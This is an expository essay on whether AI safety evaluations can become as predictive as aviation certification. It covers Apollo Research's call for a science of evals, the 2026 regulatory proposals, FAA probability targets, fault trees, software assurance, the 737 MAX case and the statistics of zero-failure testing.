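# Whether AI safety measurement can match the predictive reliability of aviation safety standards

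## The comparison between AI evaluations and aircraft testing

Before an airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority must find that its design meets published safety requirements. Some of these requirements are numerical. The manufacturer must show that the most dangerous failures are extremely improbable in an hour of flight. Airliners now have a long enough service record to check such claims, and on the whole the record supports them.

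AI developers and government institutes also test AI models before release, including the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. They give a model questions and tasks and score how it does. The score describes the model's behavior in the test, but testers cannot yet use it to establish that the model will cause serious harm less than once in a given number of hours of use. Some testers want to be able to make such claims and have pointed to aviation as a field that can.

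### Basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it, or the person using it, tries, much as a driving examiner asks a learner to park between two cars. A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. The learner's parking doesn't show whether she keeps to the speed limit on an empty road at night, so an insurer who wants to know that puts a recorder in her car.

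Government testing bodies make the same distinction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure performance on set tasks, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways.

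Assurance means both justified confidence that a system has a stated safety property and the work that produces that confidence. A house buyer who pays a surveyor to inspect the roof and wiring is buying assurance, whereas equal confidence based on a nice kitchen would be unjustified. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets stated safety requirements, as when an inspector signs a lift's certificate. How much a passenger can learn from the certificate depends on those requirements.

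A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use. If 1,000 light bulbs burn for 1,000 hours each and ten fail, the rate is ten failures in a million bulb-hours, or one per 100,000 hours. This rate describes only those bulbs. Using it to predict the failure rate of next year's bulbs requires some reason to think that the new bulbs, and the rooms people will hang them in, resemble the ones in the test.

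### Apollo Research's argument

An early and influential statement of the comparison is Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals*, a post of January 2024 from an organisation that evaluates AI models as an outside party. ("Evals" is the field's shorthand for evaluations.) The post is an informal call to other researchers, but one can set out its argument in steps:

1. In mature engineering fields, tests predict how a product will perform.
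2. Evaluations of AI models do not yet do this reliably.
3. Companies and governments are nevertheless starting to rest important decisions on them.
4. Most scientific and engineering fields mature, from exploratory research to rigorous standards that can support laws.
5. So the evaluation of AI models should go through the same process, and can.

Apollo Research illustrates its claim about mature engineering with shoes and aircraft. Shoemakers bend a shoe repeatedly to see when the material wears out. Aircraft makers test materials for fatigue, flexibility, and behaviour at different temperatures and humidities. These are all tests of materials, and the post does not explain how engineers get from results such as the lifespan of a wing panel to a measure of a whole aircraft's safety. Critics have also questioned the comparison, arguing that AI testers often need an upper bound on what a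 model can do, whereas aircraft testers need a lower bound, and that language models face a far greater variety of conditions than aircraft do.

Much of the evidence that AI evaluations fall short concerns the wording of the prompt, the text that a tester gives the model. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that subtle formatting changes could move the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a shift of about 5 points from changes as small as writing the answer options as (1) instead of (A). Rankings also depended on the testing method. Google's Gemini Ultra took the record on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, with a new prompting method. When testers instead sampled 32 answers from each model and took the majority vote, OpenAI's GPT-4 came out ahead. Days later, Microsoft published another method and narrowly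 took the record back from Gemini Ultra.

These episodes matter most for evaluations meant to find the limit of what a model can do. If a model fails a dangerous task, the tester can't be sure that it would also have failed with a better prompt. The search for better prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation. The models in Apollo Research's examples are long out of date, but the difficulty remains. In July 2026, NAAIMES still warned testers that without effective elicitation they risk badly misjudging a model, for instance by missing abilities it does not show under default settings.

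Apollo Research was thinking of decisions that depend on evaluation results under AI companies' policies, which tie safety measures to measured capabilities, and under future laws that might do the same. A company that loses a lot of money because its model failed an evaluation may well go to court, and its lawyers will then examine the evaluation. Apollo Research thought that the evaluations of the time would not withstand that scrutiny.

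The argument is weakest where it generalizes from other fields to AI. Apollo Research examines only one field, aviation, and does not discuss any that tried to make its tests predictive and failed. Fields with rigorous standards are by definition the ones where the attempt succeeded. Aircraft may be easier to predict than language models, in which case the history of aviation is a poor guide to how far evaluation can go. The argument gives a good reason to attempt a science of evaluation, but less reason to expect it to predict as reliably as aviation testing does. Apollo Research described the post as "a call for action and coordination and not a solution outline".

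### Three stages of maturity

Apollo Research says a field matures in three stages and matches each stage to a period in aviation history. The dates are Apollo's own approximations.

| Stage | State of the field | Period in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Few or no agreed practices; researchers explore procedures and define basic terms | Early twentieth century, when pioneers were mainly trying to get aircraft to fly reliably at all |
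| Maturation | Informal agreement on norms among companies, academics, auditors and policymakers, not yet firm enough for comprehensive laws | About 1920 to 1950, including the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 |
| Mature | Formal standards, statistical confidence estimates, and agreed consequences for each result | After about 1960, when statistical analysis began to back safety standards and regulators enforced more detailed rules |

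Going by these dates, the United States had a federal aviation statute more than thirty years before statistics began to support the safety standards. AI legislation could likewise come before safety measurement matures.

In February 2026, the members of the network of government AI institutes listed their points of consensus in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, coordinates the network in 2026. The members agreed that an evaluation needs a clear objective, that others should in principle be able to repeat it, and that testers should report their uncertainty. They had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them.

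The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document in July, with guidance on AI agents still to come. NAAIMES limits the first document to automated tests, most of them capability evaluations, and leaves out propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results. This fits the early part of Apollo Research's middle stage. Testers have begun to agree on how to run an evaluation properly, but the harder question of what its results imply about real use is still open.

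### What a mature field could answer

Apollo Research also lists six questions that a mature science of evaluation should be able to answer:

- What precisely does the evaluation measure, and do experts agree that it is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover? A single prompt with no paraphrases covers almost nothing.
- How well do the results hold under other conditions and in other contexts?
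- How can testers make results replicable, so that a rerun gives the same answer?
- Does the evaluation support a statistical guarantee, for instance that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use?
- How accurately do results on current systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

The guarantee of 1 in 10,000 comes closest to what an aircraft manufacturer has to show, but it has no unit. If it means 1 in 10,000 conversations, it permits nearly a thousand bad outcomes a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily. If it means 1 in 10,000 users in a year, a service with ten million users may have nearly a thousand bad outcomes in the whole year. "Bad outcome" also needs a definition, since a rude answer and help with a weapon do not belong in the same count.

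"Normal use" is probably the hardest part of the guarantee. To estimate how often something goes wrong in normal use, a tester has to draw test cases in roughly the proportions in which they occur there. Engineers call this distribution of inputs and conditions the operational profile. Without it, even a thousand passed tests don't establish the probability of failure for users, which could be higher or lower than the results suggest. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing what the tests cover and how the model performs in other conditions. It also depends on agreement about what the evaluation measures, because a precise figure for the wrong property would not be useful.

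### Three things the comparison can mean

People who say that AI should be tested like aircraft may mean different things. Some may mean that AI systems should cause serious harm as rarely as airliners do. Others may mean that AI safety should be as predictable as aviation safety, so that someone can give a well-founded estimate of how often a system will fail before it is released, and later experience confirms the estimate. Still others may mean that AI should have an authority like those in aviation, with the expertise to examine models and the legal power to keep them off the market.

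Predicting how often a product will fail is different from making it safe. A fireworks maker may know that one rocket in fifty will misfire, but the rockets are still dangerous. An AI model might run for years without harming anyone, even though nobody had adequate grounds to expect that. Institutions can also certify a product without estimating its failure rate. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution began to offer such a certificate for individual AI products, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Its assessors examine how well a company identifies, controls and manages a product's risks, which may be useful to a buyer but does not forecast how often the product will go wrong.

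The comparison between AI safety measurement and aviation standards is about how reliably each predicts failures. Greater safety and stronger institutions are separate aims, though good predictions make both easier to pursue. Without a way to predict failures, regulators have trouble knowing what to approve and engineers have trouble knowing what to fix.

### The comparison in the policy debate of 2026

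In politics, the comparison has mostly been about institutions. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The rules would cover his own company and its rivals. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. The testers could work for an agency like the FAA, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

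Amodei says he earlier preferred transparency rules, partly because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how best to test for these risks. He changed his mind because of evidence of danger, above all the ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview to threaten computer security. But evidence of danger is easier to get than evidence of safety, because a single successful attack in a test shows that a model can attack. An authority can use today's evaluations if it only blocks models after such a demonstration. Amodei also wants it to find that the remaining models "meet high standards of safety", which requires tests whose good results predict good behaviour. He does not say in the essay how far existing tests do this.

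A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for a standards body to test the most advanced models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers under federal supervision, and did not mention aircraft. The aviation language came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, who welcomed the plan in a piece titled *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, although he had himself suggested the drug regulator as a model.

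Hassabis comes closer than Amodei to addressing prediction. Under his proposal, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests would become a condition of sale in the United States once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". He does not say what would show this. If "effective" means that models that pass behave safely in use, the mandatory stage would have to wait for much the same science that Apollo Research asked for.

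Opponents have mainly criticised the institutions, not the tests' ability to predict anything. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor David Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would queue for approval while China imposed no such delay. TechCentral reported the opposite complaint from the former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler, who said that a standard without penalties is only a suggestion.

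### The UK institute's position on certification

The AI Security Institute has been more explicit than most about the limits of its tests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before its name changed from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, which it defined as a confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It said evaluations could still give a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses, check companies' claims, and help companies improve their safeguards. Two of its leaders, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, wrote in *Our First Year*, from the same period, that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorsed a model as safe.

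The institute does not appear to have revised this judgement since, and later British statements are consistent with it. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the institute's parent department left the certification of AI products out of scope. The department considered certifying the methods that assurance firms use, but found the market too immature even for that, since a certificate might suggest a consensus on best practice that did not exist. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute committed to helping establish practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

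The institute could hardly impose them at present. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing and depends on companies' goodwill. Parliament could change that with a statute. But the weakness the institute cited for not certifying models is scientific, and legal access to more models would help only to the extent that testers learned from them how to predict what a model does in use.

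## What an aircraft certificate claims and how the claim is supported

An airliner's design must meet Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations to receive a type certificate in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has closely matching standards, CS-25. Both include many requirements that have little to do with probability, such as the loads a wing must bear. The tiny failure probabilities that people cite when they compare AI with aircraft come from one section, 25.1309, on equipment and systems.

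Even that section states its requirements in words. For example, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the figures and describes one acceptable way to comply. It is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method.

### Severity classes and probability targets

A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and requires more severe conditions to be rarer.

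| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
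| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure is one in a billion. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300,000 years to fly a billion hours. An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. EASA uses the same classes and figures in its guidance. The FAA had no separate hazardous class until 2024, when it revised the rule and aligned its terms with Europe's.

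To calculate each probability, a manufacturer predicts how many times the condition will occur over the life of the entire fleet and divides by the hours the fleet will fly. The result is an average, and it is approximate because data on how often components fail are rarely precise. The FAA may therefore accept a result up to three times the target for the two rarest categories.

The 10⁻⁹ target applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all flight displays in cloud, not to the aircraft's overall crash rate. The calculation leaves out sabotage and assigns no probability to pilots' mistakes. Other sections of Part 25 cover structural strength. The FAA warns that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

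A manufacturer does not pass simply by reaching the 10⁻⁹ figure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA will also reject a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. For a very simple and conventional system, however, engineers may skip the calculation and argue from the system's redundancy and the record of similar equipment that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

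### The derivation of one in a billion

British regulators worked out the target in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with the Concorde supersonic airliner. The FAA retraces their reasoning in an appendix:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10 percent of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷.
3. An aircraft was assumed to have no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ each.

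For Concorde, the regulators stopped at the second step and set a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic conditions together. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved laborious, so in their later general requirements they gave each condition a fixed share of the limit. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982.

The first of these inputs resembles a measurement, the second was a rough estimate, and the third was an assumption that made the work manageable. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, one would occur every million hours on average, which was the rate of severe accidents from all causes when the regulators began.

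*Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives another version of the history, in which aircraft had about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four in ten million, and regulators set a target of one in ten million because they wanted an improvement. Since different starting points lead to the same answer, 10⁻⁹ looks more like a sensible round target that regulators could reconcile with the accident record than a figure they calculated from it.

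The target also dates from a time of small fleets. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ladkin, 2024), a mailing-list post, quotes a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye, published by the British Civil Aviation Authority. Lloyd and Tye imagined 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year. At a total rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, catastrophes caused by system failures would happen in that fleet about once every 33 years, which they considered close to "virtually never". Ladkin points out that Boeing has since delivered more than 11,000 of its 737s. Even 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly ten million hours in eight months, long enough to expect one catastrophe at the same rate.

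If modern airliners had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each occurring as often as the limit allows, the largest fleets would lose an aircraft to systems failures more than once a year. The FAA has kept the old values because it judges the safety achieved in service acceptable. The service record suggests that most of these conditions are much rarer than the limit, or that there are fewer than 100. Either way, the limit alone does not explain why airliners are so safe.

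### Fault trees and common causes

A manufacturer cannot fly prototypes for a billion hours, so it calculates the probability of a catastrophe from the failure rates of parts. Two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, describe the usual process. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers methods of safety assessment. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, most active civil programmes still work to the older revision, ARP4754A, though in 2026 the FAA appears to accept the newer ARP4754B in practice.

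Engineers begin early in the design with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft and each system must do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and assign each outcome a severity class. They then analyse the proposed design to see whether it can meet the targets set by these classes, and repeat the analysis on the finished design. Finally, they assess the systems together, because several minor failures at once may have more serious effects than each would alone.

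For serious failure conditions, engineers often draw a fault tree, with the condition at the top and the combinations of events that could cause it below. They multiply the probabilities of independent events when all of them must happen, and add the probabilities of rare events when any one would be enough.

Suppose that an aircraft has three flight computers and can fly safely on any one of them. Each fails about once in 1,000 hours, so on a one-hour flight the probability that a given computer fails is 10⁻³. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing all three is

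10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

Three rather unreliable computers thus appear to meet the target for a catastrophic condition. Now suppose that 1 percent of a computer's failures have a cause that disables the other two as well, such as water leaking into the bay that holds them all. The probability of losing all three from this cause is

0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵.

The true figure is about 10,000 times worse than the first estimate. A fourth computer in the same bay would hardly help, because the leak would disable it too. To get back to 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to ensure that no more than one failure in a million had a common cause.

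The FAA therefore counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A leak that disables all three computers falls under the ban on single failures that cause catastrophes, however unlikely the leak is. Engineers look for shared causes like this in three kinds of study. In a zonal analysis, they check which equipment sits close together in each part of the aircraft. In a particular risk analysis, they trace the effects of an outside event, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, through every system it might damage. In a common mode analysis, they look for shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance.

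Hidden failures also need special treatment. A backup valve may be stuck for months without anyone noticing because nobody has needed it. In the FAA's sample fault tree, one such failure occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and may go undetected for 1,000 hours, which gives it a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. The second failure that would complete the catastrophe has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours. The product is 10⁻⁹ per flight, which looks acceptable, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure exceeds a separate limit of one in 1,000. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA rule behind the circular, introduced this safeguard. Before then, FAA regulations did not rule out an aircraft that was, without anyone knowing, one further failure away from catastrophe.

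Some branches of a tree concern the conditions an aircraft meets, and the FAA supplies part of this operational profile. An engineer can put the chance of a crosswind above 20 knots at takeoff or landing at one in 100 per flight, or use the Netherlands Aerospace Centre's newer estimate of three in 1,000. Engineers usually treat conditions the aircraft is designed for, such as landing in very poor visibility, as certain to occur.

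A fault tree's estimate depends on its assumptions, which can be badly wrong for new technology. Boeing estimated that a battery on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, later urged the FAA to give its engineers guidance on checking the assumptions behind assessments of new technology. The FAA included such guidance in the 2024 circular, which requires manufacturers to justify their assumptions and allow extra margin where they cannot validate them.

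### Why software has no failure probability

Engineers can estimate how often a flight computer will fail because a chip breaks. A program does not wear out, but if it contains an error, it gives the same wrong result whenever the same inputs and internal state recur. Every copy contains the same error, so running the program on three computers offers no protection against it. To estimate the probability of a software failure, an engineer would need to know which errors remain in the program and how often flights will trigger them.

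The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the version of the circular in force until 2024, explained that its methods did not directly apply to software because "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and testing. The current version follows the same approach. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and allows manufacturers to rely on development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors throughout development.

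The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to a failure condition of the aircraft. In the fault tree, engineers assign a probability to the failure of the computer's hardware but none to errors in its software. Writers on AI who say that flight software is certified to this target have therefore misunderstood the standard.

The loss of an aircraft must be extremely improbable whatever the cause, including a single software error. The authority accepts rigorous development as sufficient grounds for believing that a software error is that unlikely to cause such a loss. It is judging the quality of the development work, and nobody has measured the resulting failure rate.

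DO-178C, published by the American standards organisation RTCA, sets out what rigorous development means for software. Its five levels correspond to the severity classes. Level A applies to software whose errors could cause or contribute to a catastrophic condition, and level E to software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

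At level A, developers turn the aircraft's needs for the software into requirements detailed enough to program from. Reviewers check that each requirement is accurate and that every piece of code traces back to one. Testers write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and then measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. If part of the code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

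Higher levels require stricter test coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Suppose that a program allows the spoilers, the panels that help an aircraft slow down after landing, to open if the pilot has armed a lever and there is weight on either the left or the right wheels. Four tests are enough:

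| Test | Lever armed | Weight on left wheels | Weight on right wheels | Spoilers may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. The outcome changes in each pair. Testing every combination would take eight tests here, but more than a million for a decision with 20 conditions. MC/DC can require as few as 21 tests for a decision of that size.

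MC/DC cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought of. For example, if the spoilers should also stay shut above a certain speed but the requirements omit this, the program will pass all four tests and still be dangerous.

### The eight steps from environment to assurance case

Software testing is thus one part of a longer process. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, reduce that process to eight steps. Both are specialists in critical systems who have worked on safety cases for decades. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a set altitude can serve as the example:

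1. Engineers describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors with the ways they fail.
2. They state the system requirements. The autopilot must keep the altitude within a certain range. How it will do this comes later.
3. They analyse the hazards, such as the autopilot pushing the nose down when nobody has told it to.
4. They set safety requirements that limit how often such things may happen and demand layers of protection, so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.
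5. They validate these requirements, which means establishing that they deal with all the hazards. A protective measure can bring new hazards. A fire suppression system in the electronics bay, for example, can itself fail. Engineers repeat the analysis until nothing new turns up.
6. They write the system specification, which describes how the autopilot will work. If they notice a new hazard while doing so, they go back to the earlier steps.
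7. They build the system and verify it, showing that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
8. They assemble an assurance case, an argument backed by evidence that all of this was enough. The authority can use it to decide whether the aircraft may enter service.

The functional hazard assessment belongs to the third step, and most of DO-178C belongs to the seventh. All eight steps depend on knowing where the system will operate. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

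### Requirements and verification in the accident record

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft was caused by a failure in the seventh step, verification. They attribute all failures to the fifth step, requirements validation, sometimes together with the steps before it or with wider organisational failings. They find this striking because verification mostly uses elementary methods, such as code reviews and testing. These methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do them.

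Taken literally, the claim is too broad, since aircraft also crash because of weather, maintenance and pilots' mistakes. It makes more sense if limited to accidents in which the aircraft's own systems, especially their software, did something dangerous. The FAA partly supported this narrower claim when it explained its 2024 rule, blaming some past accidents and incidents on design standards that did too little about hidden failures. In those cases a manufacturer could have met every requirement and still built a dangerous aircraft.

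Some failures are hard to classify as either programming errors or gaps in the requirements. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth and climbed steeply while losing speed. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft's software had begun to use data from an accelerometer that had failed years earlier and that it should have ignored. This looks like a programming error that verification should have caught. It can equally be called a gap in the requirements, because Australian investigators found that the testers had worked from the original requirements, which did not include this combination of failures.

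Boeing found a plainer programming error in its 787 during laboratory testing. A counter in the generator control software would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and the aircraft could then lose all AC power. The FAA ordered operators to switch the power off periodically. The error had gone undetected in verification, but it caused no accident.

The closest thing to a fatal counterexample is the crash of a military transport, an Airbus A400M, near Seville in May 2015. It was on its first flight, and four of the six people on board died. Engine control software had been installed incorrectly during final assembly, and three of the four engines lacked data they needed. The crash resulted from a fault in the aircraft as built rather than an overlooked hazard, but the fault affected one newly assembled aircraft, not the certified design.

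These cases weaken the claim for certified airliners but don't refute it. Errors do get past verification, but so far engineers or pilots have dealt with them before anyone died. The distinction between the two kinds of failure also makes Bloomfield and Rushby's claim easier to defend, because when testers derive their tests from the requirements, almost any behaviour they fail to test can count as a missing requirement.

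### The 737 MAX crashes

Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air aircraft crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS, which Boeing added because the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

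According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. A Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email, which congressional investigators later published, whether MCAS was vulnerable to such a failure. Boeing's crucial mistake was to assume that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and quickly counteract it with the trim controls, as they would with other stabiliser faults. On that assumption, Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major.

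The NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without simulating the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and neither crew did so in time.

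The classification determined which requirements applied. A major condition may occur about once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. If a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours, for example, a design that relies on that sensor alone meets the target for a major condition but misses the target for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. Even a perfect measurement of the sensor's failure rate would not have revealed that the condition was in the wrong class.

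Estimating the probability that pilots would respond correctly might have exposed the problem. Even if 99 crews in 100 coped with the failure, the aircraft would crash once in ten million hours, 100 times the allowed rate. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a failure and can respond without excessive workload, the analysis may treat the response as successful, which in effect assumes that the pilots never fail.

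The crashes therefore fit Bloomfield and Rushby's account. MCAS did what its specification required, and better verification of the code would have confirmed that. To return the aircraft to service, Boeing changed what MCAS was required to do. MCAS now compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that, among other things, told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers must check, with the help of pilots and human factors specialists, that pilots will recognise a warning. They must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. In complex situations, they may have to confirm the specialists' opinion in a simulator or in flight.

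## How much testing a failure rate requires

Aviation authorities accept rigorous software development in place of a measured failure rate, because measuring a rate as low as one in a billion would take an impractical amount of testing. The same short calculation gives the amount of testing needed for a chatbot or an autopilot.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. A tester runs n tests, each independent of the others and drawn from the conditions of real use. The probability that she sees no failures is

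(1 − p)ⁿ.

If she does see none, she will want to know how large p could still be. By the usual convention, she rules out any value of p that would have given such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. The equation therefore reduces to

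p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than three times in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one test fails. For a system that runs continuously, the tester counts hours instead of tests, and three billion hours is about 342,000 years.

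The method works well for modest targets. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes its use on software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup without software. The operating company agreed to put it through 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, more than the 4,603 needed for 99 percent confidence.

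Both sides accepted that the simulator produced emergencies in realistic proportions and that the testers could tell whether the software had responded correctly. Testers of AI models can rarely assume either.

Littlewood and Wright were mainly interested in what should happen after a failure. One proposal was to fix the fault and repeat the same test from the beginning. They objected that this ignores the evidence from the failure. Even if nobody fixed anything, a system tested repeatedly would eventually pass. Under their alternative, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it fails on the last demand, another 2,033 are enough. They assume that the repair introduces no new faults, which is harder to assume of an AI model because further training to correct one behaviour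 can change others.

The bound also depends on the tests being independent. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions for a chatbot and rewords each in 1,000 ways. If all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, her million tests count as only 1,000, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

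### Butler and Finelli's calculation

The best-known application of this arithmetic to flight software dates from 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long testers would have to wait on average for the first failure:

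| Units on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought such systems would rarely be cheap enough to test more than ten units. Even then, one failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a careful tester would have to wait for several.

Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait with reliability-growth models. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the error, and resume testing. They record how the failure rate falls with each repair and extend the trend to predict the final version's rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program at first failed on 98 percent of inputs and, after six repairs, on fewer than one in 1,000.

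The trend was encouraging, but to meet the target, a program that handles ten inputs a second for ten hours has to fail less than about three times in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to find and remove 23 errors, and the later ones would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected wait for the last error ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These projections generously assume that a trend fitted to a handful of repairs would continue until the programs met the target.

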